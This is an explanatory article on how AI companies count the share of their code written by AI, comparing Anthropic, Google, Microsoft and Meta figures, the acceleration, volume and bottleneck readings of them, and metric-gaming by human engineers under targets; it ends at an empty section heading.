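# How much code and research work AI does inside AI companies: the reported figures and what they measure

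## How a share of AI-written code is counted

Several AI companies publish the percentage of their own code that AI systems write. One of the latest figures comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In an amended filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Europa Press shortened this to 90% of Anthropic's code in its headline, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

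Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the automation of AI development, reports an AI-written share of more than 80% for May 2026, counting only lines of code that went into production. A footnote adds that Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, an estimate that included scripts and experimental code. Readers need to know which code each percentage covers before they can ask whether such figures show AI speeding up AI development or mainly AI writing more of the code.

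People cite these figures as evidence that AI research may be among the first kinds of work to be automated. An AI company can adopt its own tools as soon as they work, without a licence or outside approval, so changes may appear there early. For much the same reason, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) treats Anthropic as a possible leading indicator for the wider economy.

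### From a task to merged code

A programmer usually starts with a task, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and works on a private copy of the files. They edit the code, run it, and run automated tests, small programs that check whether the software still behaves as it should. When the result looks right, the programmer saves the edits as one or more commits (recorded sets of changes) and opens a pull request, which submits the changes for review. A colleague reads them, may ask for corrections, and approves them. The code is then merged, or added to the shared codebase that everyone else builds on. A version-control system keeps the history, including who committed each line.

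Google's unit of work is the change list, which Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) define in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* as one self-contained change that has gone into version control after code review. Merged code is meaningful as a measure because a person or an automated reviewer has judged it fit to keep. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, a newsletter issue commenting on a Google figure from 2024, pointed out that Google let no AI-generated code reach users without human review, even though it also tested heavily and released new code in stages. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge.

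AI can save engineers hours on tasks such as looking for information and reviewing code without changing the share of code counted as AI-written. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* analysed 1,110 open-ended survey answers from the third quarter of 2025, in which Google's software engineers described how they use AI. Most of the answers concerned generating code, looking for information, reviewing code and testing.

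A lot of code never reaches review. Someone writes a script to convert a data file, draw a graph or start an experiment, and runs it only once. Such scripts are common in research, and people ask for more of them when a tool can produce one in seconds.

Anthropic describes engineering as writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing the training of models, and research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. A share of code measures the code that both produce, but captures very little of the decision-making in research. When Anthropic began to publish a separate measure of AI R&D (the research and engineering that produces new AI models), the figure was far smaller than the share of code. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of that work.

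### Autocomplete, chat and coding agents

The phrase "written by AI" covers tools that leave very different amounts of work to the person. Autocomplete suggests the next words or lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts them by pressing a key. In four weeks of March 2025, Google's engineers accepted 45% of the suggestions that stayed on their screens long enough to count, and each accepted suggestion added 62 characters on average, roughly a line of code. The tool saved the engineer some typing after the engineer had already decided which file to open, where to put the cursor and what to write.

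With a chatbot, the programmer describes what is needed and copies the answer into a file. Code editors have since added a version of this. In Google's Transform Code feature, an engineer selects existing code and types a short instruction, and the tool proposes an edit for the engineer to accept or reject. The instructions average 37 characters, and "add tests" is a typical one.

A coding agent edits files, runs the code and corrects its own errors over many steps. The programmer may give it a goal and come back an hour later to a finished pull request. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

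Agents also make the older ways of counting harder to apply. With autocomplete, a tool can record the keypress that accepts a suggestion. An agent may write 400 lines, fail a test, delete most of them and write 300 others before the programmer accepts anything. barazany.dev's *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)* (2026) is a practitioner's account of measuring one company's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It dismisses the "lines accepted" counter in most coding tools as a relic of the autocomplete era.

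### The four choices behind a percentage

The AI-written share is the fraction of a specified body of code that is credited to an AI system. Whoever calculates it must decide what counts as AI-written, what total to divide by, which unit to count in, and how to determine who wrote what. Each decision can change the result by tens of percentage points.

*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) calculates AI's share of code by dividing the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones engineers typed by hand. The result was 50%. The formula does not subtract accepted characters that an engineer later deletes.

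AI-generated code that a developer later edits is also hard to classify. Larridin, which sells software for measuring AI use, gives the example of a developer who rewrites 50 AI-generated lines into 30. Most tools count the result as AI-assisted, though it mixes machine and human work. An even looser rule counts a whole change as agent-assisted if an agent took any part in it, so a 500-line change can count even if the agent only corrected a single comment.

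**The body of code.** AI's share depends heavily on which code is counted in the total. Using Google data from March 2025, Tabachnyk and colleagues report that AI autocomplete wrote 28.7% of code when the total includes text that engineers copied and pasted, and 70.6% when it doesn't. Both percentages cover the same engineers over the same four weeks. They imply that of every 100 characters that entered the files, about 29 came from AI, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. (Even the larger total omits whole-file pastes and pastes of 1,000 characters or more.) Google's 50% figure from 2024 also left out pasted text, so the comparable figure for 2025 is 70.6%. Comparing it with 28.7% would wrongly suggest that Google's engineers were using AI less.

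A whole company must also choose whether to divide by new code, merged code or everything in its codebase. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) stresses that the 75% share Google reported in April 2026 covered only new code. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the software Google already runs came from AI.

The share also depends on whether throwaway scripts are counted. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside estimate from an AI safety organisation, put the AI-written share of merged lines at Anthropic at around 50%. Counting all code that was of any use, including scripts that someone ran once, would bring it closer to 90%. AI companies' models also write enormous amounts of code as training exercises, which no employee would ever have written. Redwood Research leaves out this code and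 other machine-made training data, and counts the sort of work that the company's staff do or might otherwise have done. Without some such limit, the share at any AI company would presumably approach 100% whatever its engineers were doing.

Build tools, the programs that turn source code into a working product, often generate code too, using fixed rules rather than AI. Anthropic includes this code in its total and counts it as code that Claude did not write. JetBrains, which makes code editors, divides AI-generated lines by the sum of AI-generated and human-authored lines, so its formula leaves out code from build tools.

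AI-written code can be counted in characters or lines. Characters suit autocomplete, where a suggestion may finish half a line. Lines are the usual unit for merged code, but a count may include deleted lines as well as added ones. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics*, the documentation for its Copilot coding assistant, covers lines suggested, added or deleted, so an agent that deletes 500 obsolete lines can register as much activity as one that writes 500. GitHub offers the metric only as a "directional" measure.

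The share also depends on whether lines or changes, such as commits and pull requests, are counted. Chan (2026), in *How Much Code Is Written by AI in 2026?*, compares Google's figure of 75% of new code with an estimate by the analytics firm GitClear that about a quarter of commits show measurable AI assistance. Those figures come from different populations, but the difference in unit alone can produce a gap of that size. If a team merges 100 AI-assisted pull requests of 10 lines each and one hand-written pull request of 1,000 lines, AI-assisted work makes up 99% of its pull requests and 50% of its lines.

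**Attribution.** The remaining choice is how to decide whether a person or an AI gets credit for a line. Version-control history records who committed the code. Exceeds AI's *How to Verify What Percentage of Your Code Is AI Generated* warns that a line written by AI therefore appears under the name of the human who committed it. A count based on that history alone would understate the AI share, perhaps drastically.

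Coding tools keep their own logs, which are more informative but describe an earlier stage of the work. *What is the definition of Accepted AI lines*, a help page from the engineering analytics company Span, explains why a customer may see accepted AI lines exceed 100% of merged lines. The tool logs a line when the developer accepts it, and much of what developers accept never gets merged. If someone accepts 300 lines, deletes 200 and merges the other 100, the ratio is 300%. Span's later guidance, *Understanding Accepted AI Lines vs. All Merged Lines*, calls the ratio a comparison of volumes and directs customers who want true attribution to the traces that agents leave.

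Some products infer authorship from timing. GitKraken's *AI-Assisted Percentage* counts a commit made outside a pull request as AI-assisted if AI activity occurs within a set time before or after it, 60 minutes by default. This method tends to overcount, because an engineer could ask an agent a question at 2:00, type a change by hand and commit it at 2:45, and the whole change would count as AI-assisted. Anthropic acknowledges gaps in the system that traces lines to Claude, and any line the system misses counts as not Claude's, so its method tends to undercount.

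Another method is to ask people for estimates. EconoTimes describes a survey by the software firm Sonar in which 979 respondents estimated, on average, that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The respondents were relying on memory, and the definition is generous because it includes code that AI only assisted with. All of them had used AI at work in the preceding year. Averaging this figure with Google's 75% would not give a share for the industry.

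### One team, four shares

Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines of code in a month. A coding agent wrote 6,000 of them, engineers accepted 1,000 from autocomplete and typed 2,000 by hand, and ordinary build tools generated the other 1,000. The agent also wrote 5,000 lines of scripts that the team used but never merged. Assume for now that the team can correctly identify the source of every line.

| Counting rule | Lines credited to AI | Lines in total | AI-written share |
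|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's merged lines only | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| Autocomplete also earns credit | 7,000 | 10,000 | 70% |
| Build-tool output left out of the total | 7,000 | 9,000 | 78% |
| Unmerged scripts also included | 12,000 | 14,000 | 86% |

The team did the same work in every row, but a reader who saw 60% in one report and 86% in the next might mistake the difference for half a year of progress in AI. All four rules are defensible, and the best one depends on the purpose. A manager worried about maintaining the codebase has little reason to count deleted scripts, while someone studying how researchers spend their days would want to include them.

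Other counting rules give results well outside the range in the table. If the 10,000 lines arrived in 50 pull requests and the agent took some part in 45 of them, 90% of the team's changes were agent-assisted. If the team added its lines to an older, hand-written codebase of 990,000 lines, AI wrote 0.7% of all its code. Attribution errors also change the share. If the logging system missed a tenth of the agent's merged lines, the 60% would fall to 54%.

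Anthropic's production figure resembles the upper rows of the table because it includes build-tool output in the total and excludes scripts. The estimate of 90% or more from Anthropic's leaders includes scripts, so it is closer to the bottom row. The phrase "contributions to its codebase", used in headlines in November 2026, could by itself describe several of the rows. No row shows the team's uplift, which is how much more its members got done with AI than they would have without it. The 2,000 lines that the engineers typed may have taken them most of the month.

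## Three readings of the figures

People who agree on how a company counted its AI-written share can still draw opposite conclusions from it. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the automation of AI R&D. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, describes some observers who take the use of AI inside AI companies as evidence that fully automated research is on its way, and others who see only a "mundane extension" of existing software tools.

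By late 2026 people were reading the companies' figures in three main ways. The acceleration reading is that AI already does much of the work of building AI, and that the gains compound. The volume reading is that the percentages measure little more than how much text a machine produced. The bottleneck reading is that the percentages are real, but judgement, review, computing power and organisation determine how fast AI improves.

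### The acceleration reading

*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which Anthropic published in June 2026, makes the fullest case for acceleration. It also addresses the objection that people at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on, and that this choice may matter more than anything else. If so, even an excellent AI assistant would leave the hard part of research to people.

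Favaro and Clark answer that ideas that change the whole field, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's leading language models), arrive years apart. In between, they say, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. They argue that Claude now excels at this cycle, so AI can do much of the work that moves the field forward.

In one of their examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and some text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days. The company needed the fix to train its models, though it wasn't a scientific discovery.

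Favaro and Clark estimate that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and Claude takes over the other 95%, a researcher who only sets directions could steer up to twenty times as many projects. They regard this as the conservative version of their argument, because it holds even if Claude never acquires "research taste", the ability to pick problems that matter and recognise a dead end. In the bolder version, AI systems eventually learn taste too, as they learned to explain why a joke is funny.

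A tool that doubled engineers' speed but never improved would raise the pace of development once, without compounding. But engineers use coding agents to help build the next ones, so each improvement could bring the following one sooner. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, which Favaro and Clark define as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. They write that Anthropic has not reached that point and that nobody should treat it as inevitable. In the near future, they expect AI to do a large part of the development while people set research directions and judge the results.

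OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is more guarded. OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Some of OpenAI's evidence concerns how often researchers ask for help, rather than the volume of code. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal help channels. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents are removing one obstacle to research. It bases its broader claim, that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" progress, partly on an impression shared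 by many of its staff.

This reading also has outside support. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that AI capabilities had been advancing faster since October 2025 and that AI's contribution to AI R&D probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but says the estimates could be wrong. METR's conclusion is about what models can do, so it could hold even if every published figure for AI's share of code were meaningless.

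### The volume reading

A sceptic can accept every published percentage and still question whether it shows that work has become faster. Suppose an engineer who used to type 100 lines a day now asks an agent for the same 100 lines. Her AI-written share has gone from zero to 100%, but she finishes earlier only if explaining the task, waiting for the agent and checking its code take less time than writing the lines herself.

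Redwood Research objects that nobody knows how to convert the AI-written share of code into a speed-up for engineers. It still sees "some predictive signal" in some versions of the figure, such as the share of merged lines, and these are easier to measure than the speed-up itself.

Programmers distrusted line counts long before coding agents existed. Two programs that do the same job can differ greatly in length, and the shorter one is often easier to maintain. Someone who spends a week replacing 3,000 tangled lines with 300 clear ones has improved the software, but their output that week would look low if measured by lines added.

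When people typed code by hand, its volume at least showed that somebody had thought it worth the effort of writing. The engineer Charity Majors, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that in 2025 code became "effectively free and instant" to generate and lines of code became disposable. If she is right, line counts were losing much of the little meaning they had while AI companies were publicising them.

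Such a loose measure also makes predictions hard to check. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months. That October, Redwood Research judged the 90% prediction probably false in any straightforward sense, while Amodei was apparently calling it "absolutely true". The share at Anthropic depended heavily on which code one included, so each side could cite a count that supported its view.

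Several of the companies that publish these figures also have a commercial interest in them, because they sell coding tools and a high share among their own engineers is good advertising. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, observed that most of the people who spoke of AI writing 90% of code had been selling AI tools.

Investors also hear these figures. The Next Web reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement "a key component of the AI investment thesis" and admitted that current AI revenue can't justify what companies are spending on equipment. A company that must raise money on that thesis has good reason to show that AI is already helping to build AI.

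The companies can reply that they themselves disclose the limits of their figures. Anthropic warns that its line counts almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. OpenAI says data on code volume are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because the relationship between code volume and research progress is uncertain. OpenAI also published an appendix on its methods and argues that AI companies should have to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) called the picture of internal automation in OpenAI's post "unusually granular".

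Developers with no AI model to sell have reported similar shares. After his remark about sellers, Willison added that he was now hearing the same idea from more credible people. His example was Armin Ronacher, the creator of Flask, a popular tool for building web applications. Ronacher (2025) estimated that AI had written more than 90% of one component at his new company. The component sends and receives email and had about 40,000 lines of code. Ronacher had long been sceptical, and he held the code to a high standard.

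Ronacher's experience is good evidence that a skilled developer can work this way. It is weaker evidence about large companies, because he was building a new service with few dependencies, while many engineers at Google or Microsoft must change old systems that other teams rely on. He also warned that agents make it easy to create systems that appear to behave correctly but whose behaviour in operation is unclear. A developer could therefore reach 90% and still have a lot of checking to do.

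Some of the same companies' leaders have also asked for ways to slow down, but these appeals are weak evidence about motive in either direction. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, another AI company, are among those behind a joint statement that Clark reproduced on his website. It warns that AI capabilities may grow faster than people can understand or control, and that society may need "the option to buy time". *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2* sets out what he thinks AI legislation should include. People who only want to sell a product don't usually ask to slow down, but a warning that AI may soon automate AI research also supports the investment case Sekhon described.

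Because the companies publish caveats, they can't fairly be accused of concealing what is wrong with the figures. Selection is still a problem, because each company decides which numbers to publish and when, and outsiders usually can't recount the code. Headlines that quote "90%" also seldom have room to explain what it covers.

### The bottleneck reading

AI could write most of a company's code and save its engineers real effort without making AI improve much faster, because a shortage of code may not be what limits progress.

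Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the process *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of the time needed to develop a model and that agents do it ten times as fast. Development then becomes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, development would be only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before.

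Favaro and Clark accept this rule. If AI did 95% of the process instantly, the whole process would be at most twenty times faster. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the remaining part is, which depends on whether one measures it in human effort or calendar days. Favaro and Clark write that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires computing power. A training run that needs three weeks on a cluster takes that long whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

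Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. These findings are compatible because one stage can become much faster while the whole process, from first idea to finished model, takes about as long as before.

The companies that make the case for acceleration have run into bottlenecks too. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as staff began to push more code through the organisation. An automated reviewer may relieve it, but other limits remain. Favaro and Clark describe an explosion of ideas, tools and simulations, far more than the company can pursue, so someone has to decide which to drop.

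Computing power is another limit, and OpenAI expects it to matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August 2026, OpenAI had to confine work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the allocation of processors to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the lost allocation, so there was evidently demand for the processors from other experiments. OpenAI also found that each active experimenter now runs more experiments, but it is hard to credit this increase to agents alone because the company's supply of computing power has also grown significantly.

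Judgement may be harder to speed up than review or computing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. An agent can use a software test to check within seconds whether its code works, so it can retry many times. No comparable test shows whether a research question was worth asking. In their group's first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced. If the gap lasts, agents could write nearly all of a laboratory's code while its researchers still make the most important decisions.

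People sometimes cite these three researchers for a stronger claim about AI companies than they make. Their argument about bottlenecks applies to society at large, where they expect human and organisational change to set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed that view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it.

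Checking results can hold up research even when ideas are plentiful. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, describes validation as the new bottleneck in science. It says agents may soon propose so many hypotheses that scientists struggle to test them and peer reviewers struggle to keep up. The essay is about science in general, but an AI researcher with fifty plausible ideas and enough computing power to try five has much the same problem.

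Some of the evidence against the bottleneck reading comes from Google DeepMind. In an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This seems to contradict the October report.

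Some of the conflict may come from different uses of the term. The News International uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, which requires much less than Favaro and Clark's fully autonomous system. AI's help could also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, if each new gain is harder to find than the last. Or the laboratory's experience may have changed in the weeks between the two accounts.

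METR's study of Anthropic is a more direct challenge. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further. That is hard to reconcile with what Google reported a month earlier, unless the two companies differ a good deal.

### Five disputed questions

Few people hold just one of these readings. OpenAI, for example, reports that agents are speeding up its research, but it also warns against reading much into code volume and expects other bottlenecks to limit the overall pace. The disagreements are over five questions.

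1. What do the figures count? People who take the volume reading suspect that much of the apparent growth comes from generous counting, while Favaro and Clark point out that Anthropic's narrower count is still very high.

2. Does more code mean more output? Extra lines might be new features and overdue repairs, or they might be padding that someone will later have to maintain. Even useful code adds little to progress if it then waits weeks for review.

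3. Are staff estimates reliable? Engineers who say that AI has made them several times faster know their own work better than any outsider. They have no way, however, of watching themselves do the same task without AI, and Favaro and Clark themselves expect that their colleagues' estimates were somewhat too high.

4. How much of research do the figures cover? Code is the easiest part to count. If choosing experiments and interpreting results make up only a small part of the work, as Favaro and Clark believe, a high share of code says a lot about AI R&D. If those decisions determine how fast the field moves, the same share says far less.

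5. Is AI progress as a whole faster, and is AI the reason? A clear acceleration would count heavily against the bottleneck reading. It would still leave the question of cause open, since the companies have also been adding computing power, and more computing power speeds up research whether or not AI writes the code.

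## The shares reported by Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google has reported shares of AI-written code since 2022, when Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* put the figure at 2.6%. That share came from an autocomplete tool that finished single lines. Engineers accepted a quarter of the suggestions they saw, and accepted suggestions averaged 21 characters. By April 2026, Google's figure was 75%. The rise may reflect changes in the tools, the way of counting, or both.

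### Google's figures since 2024

Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the share as 25% in 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. These are round numbers, and the executives' own wording varied more. The October 2024 figure appears in Pichai (2024), the Google chief executive's published remarks on quarterly results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, published the next three figures in the transcripts *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) and *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). The April 2026 figure comes from Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), an announcement for a customer conference.

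| Date | Speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | "more than a quarter of all new code", which engineers then "reviewed and accepted" |
| April 2025 | Sundar Pichai | "well over 30%" of checked-in code "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" |
| October 2025 | Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer | "nearly half of all code generated by AI" |
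| February 2026 | Anat Ashkenazi | "About 50% of our codes are written by agents, coding agents" |
| April 2026 | Sundar Pichai | "75% of all new code" is "AI-generated and approved by engineers" |

The April 2025 wording is the loosest. Read literally, it would count all of any merged change in which an engineer accepted even one AI suggestion. Pichai was probably paraphrasing an existing measure rather than introducing a new one, since he was answering an analyst's question aloud and described his earlier 25% figure in the same words.

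Ashkenazi said in February 2026 that coding agents wrote half of Google's code. If she meant agents alone, autocomplete would have brought the total well over 50%, but two months later Pichai gave 50% as the figure for all AI-generated code the previous autumn. Ashkenazi may have used "agents" to mean all of Google's AI coding tools, so outsiders can't tell from her remark how far Google's engineers had moved from accepting suggestions to handing over whole tasks.

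Pichai wrote in April that Google was "now shifting to truly agentic workflows", in which engineers direct groups of agents, so the 75% probably covers a mixture of older and newer tools. As an example, he said agents and engineers had together completed a complex code migration (moving existing software to a new system or format) six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Google chose the example, and Semafor wrote that outsiders can hardly check such comparisons. EconoTimes still gave Google's share as 75% in late October 2026.

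### How Google counts

Google has published a formula for measuring how much code its autocomplete tool writes, but the result doesn't match what its executives told investors. In June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that AI supplied 50% of the characters that engineers either typed or accepted as suggestions. Four months later, Pichai told investors that AI generated a little over a quarter of new code. The two figures must have measured different things, since Google's engineers surely didn't halve their use of AI in four months.

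Pasted text is the most likely explanation. When Tabachnyk and colleagues added it to the total for March 2025, AI's share fell from 70.6% to 28.7%. If engineers pasted text in the same proportion in June 2024, including it would lower that month's figure from 50% to about 20%. AI's share would then have risen from about 20% in June 2024 to just over 25% in October and 28.7% the following March, close to the trend Pichai described.

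The 28.7% doesn't quite match the "well over 30%" that Pichai gave in April 2025. It measures autocomplete, and Pichai may have added code from Google's other AI tools. One of these, which adapts pasted code to the file around it, already accounted for about 2% of code by mid-2024, by Google's narrower count. He may also have used a different method, such as counting lines in merged changes, that happened to give similar numbers. Tabachnyk and colleagues don't connect their measure to his figures.

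The autocomplete share could also rise without the AI model writing better code. Google's tool often failed to help fast typists, because each keystroke changed the request before the model could answer. Engineers then changed the tool to reuse recent answers. If the model had already proposed "Build" after the letter B and the programmer then typed "u", the tool could offer the remaining "ild" at once. This raised the AI-written share by 41% relative to its earlier level. Showing the model more of the relevant code added another 11%, in a two-week experiment with more than 2,500 engineers in each group.

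Much of the rise in the percentage came from delivering a few words faster, which helped the people typing but did not mean that the AI had taken on harder work. Tabachnyk and colleagues call the share a "proxy" for productivity and say that real changes in productivity are harder to measure.

It isn't clear whether Google kept this method when it moved to agents. To apply it to them, Google would have to choose between counting the code an agent first wrote and the code that was finally merged. Tabachnyk and colleagues define their measure only for autocomplete. They treat agents as a newer kind of tool that companies had not yet used long enough to study in the same depth.

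Google's April 2026 announcement doesn't give a formula for the 75% figure. Google compares it directly with 50% the previous autumn, which implies that it considers the two figures comparable, and they may well be. But if the company switched from counting accepted characters to counting whole agent-written files, some of the increase would come from the new method.

Even with an unchanged method, a rise from 50% to 75% can reflect very different changes in the work. Suppose engineers write 100 lines a day by hand and AI writes another 100. The share reaches 75% if the engineers cut back to 50 lines and AI writes 150, so the company produces as much code as before with half the typing. It also reaches 75% if the engineers still write 100 lines and AI writes 300, which gives them twice as much code to review. The percentage alone can't distinguish these cases, and Google has not published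 the totals alongside it.

### What approval by engineers adds

Pichai's statements of October 2024 and April 2026 both mention that engineers approve the AI's code. The Pragmatic Engineer found this detail of the 2024 statement more interesting than the 25% figure. Because the code must be approved, the figures exclude suggestions that engineers rejected and drafts they abandoned. Approval also means that a person took responsibility for putting the code into Google's software.

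Approval is weaker evidence of quality than it may sound. Google's engineers review one another's changes whether or not AI wrote them, so requiring approval doesn't set a higher standard for AI-generated code than for handwritten code. Approval also doesn't show how closely the engineer read the code. An engineer can judge a half-line suggestion at a glance, but might need an afternoon to understand an agent's changes to 40 files.

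In 2024, Google engineers Chandra and Tabachnyk observed that the author of code "increasingly becomes a reviewer", and warned that the time spent reviewing suggestions must be weighed against their value. Reading the AI's edits took enough time that Google later redesigned how its Transform Code tool displays them, making it easier to see which lines had changed. In a randomised comparison, the new display cut review time by 7%.

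Two people normally check code written with autocomplete. The engineer writing it accepts each suggestion, and a colleague reviews the finished change. If an agent writes the whole change and only the engineer who requested it reads it, the code gets one human check instead of two. Google could truthfully describe the code as "approved by engineers" in either case. Engineers also use AI during the review process. By June 2024, Google's engineers were resolving more than 8% of reviewers' comments on their code with AI help.

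### Microsoft's share in some projects

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. The range covers only those projects, but people often repeat it as Microsoft's company-wide share.

If AI writes 25% of the code in projects that produce a fifth of a company's code, and 5% everywhere else, the company-wide share is 9%. Executives are also most likely to mention projects that use AI heavily, which creates a selection effect. Microsoft's other projects might have had shares close to the range Nadella gave, but we can't tell from his statement.

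He also did not make clear whether he meant new code or all the code in those projects. Some of Microsoft's software dates from long before AI coding tools. To have written 30% of all the code in a large, old project by April 2025, AI would have had to produce an enormous amount in a short time. It would be much less surprising if AI had written 30% of the project's new code.

TechSpot makes Microsoft look far behind by comparing Nadella's range with the 75% that Google announced a year after he spoke. In the same month as Nadella's remark, Pichai put Google's share at "well over 30%". The two companies were reporting fairly similar numbers at the time, although Google's covered the whole company and Microsoft's only part of it. The extra year could account for most of the difference between 30% and 75%.

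Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said at around the same time that he expected AI to generate 95% of code within five years. This is a forecast for programming in about 2030, so it doesn't measure Microsoft's own share in 2025.

### Meta's targets

The best-known figures for Meta are goals that managers set for their engineers, so they don't show how much code AI actually wrote. In the fourth quarter of 2025, some groups aimed for 55% of code changes to be agent-assisted. For the first half of 2026, one group wanted 65% of its engineers to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI. TechSpot, citing internal documents, describes these as formal targets for AI use.

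The 55% and 65% goals also can't be compared, because the first is the percentage of changes and the second is the percentage of engineers who pass a threshold.

Semafor wrote that Meta was aiming for "similar levels" to Google's 75% by the middle of 2026. This is easy to misread, because the Meta group could meet its goal with AI's share of its code anywhere from about 49% to about 91%. This range assumes that every engineer in the group contributes the same amount of code and that exactly 65% of them pass the 75% threshold. The share is about 49% if those engineers only just pass and their colleagues use no AI, and about 91% if they write everything with AI and their colleagues fall just short. The phrase "with AI" widens the range further, because it may include code that an engineer wrote with only a little help.

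Targets can also raise a reported share without much change in the work. Suppose an engineer merges 20 changes in a month, eight of them (40%) with an agent's help. To reach a 55% target, she needs the agent's help on three more of the 20. She can write those three by hand, then ask the agent to reword a comment in each. All three now count as agent-assisted, even though the agent saved her no time and may have slowed her down.

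A target for AI's share of code also rewards longer code. If an engineer writes 100 lines by hand and an agent writes 150, AI's share is 60%. If the agent takes 400 lines to do the same job, the share rises to 80% and the engineer passes Meta's 75% threshold, although the longer version would be harder to maintain. Even an engineer who isn't trying to raise the share has less reason to ask the agent for shorter code.

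The pressure increases when managers consider AI use in performance reviews, because pay and promotion may then depend on it. Someone who could correct a misspelt name in ten seconds has a reason to ask an agent to do it. Managers who are judged by their group's total may likewise prefer a definition of "agent-assisted" that counts more changes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

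Gains that follow a target can still be real. People often ignore tools that would help them, out of habit or because they don't notice them. At Google, Tabachnyk and colleagues tested a small floating button for editing code with AI, which appeared when an engineer selected some code. In an experiment with more than 10,000 engineers in each group, the button increased the number of people who used the feature by 64% and the number of requests by 40%. A target might similarly lead reluctant engineers to try an agent, and some would keep using it because it helped.

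Google's autocomplete team wanted to increase the share of code written by AI, but it also tried to keep the acceptance rate steady. Engineers reject more suggestions when they are poor or annoying, so this made it harder to raise the share by showing more bad code. A target for agents would need a comparable safeguard, such as the number of faults that appear after merging or the time colleagues spend on review. Otherwise, if the share jumps at the end of a quarter, a manager won't know whether engineers changed how they work or only how they record their work.

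### Shares in the wider industry

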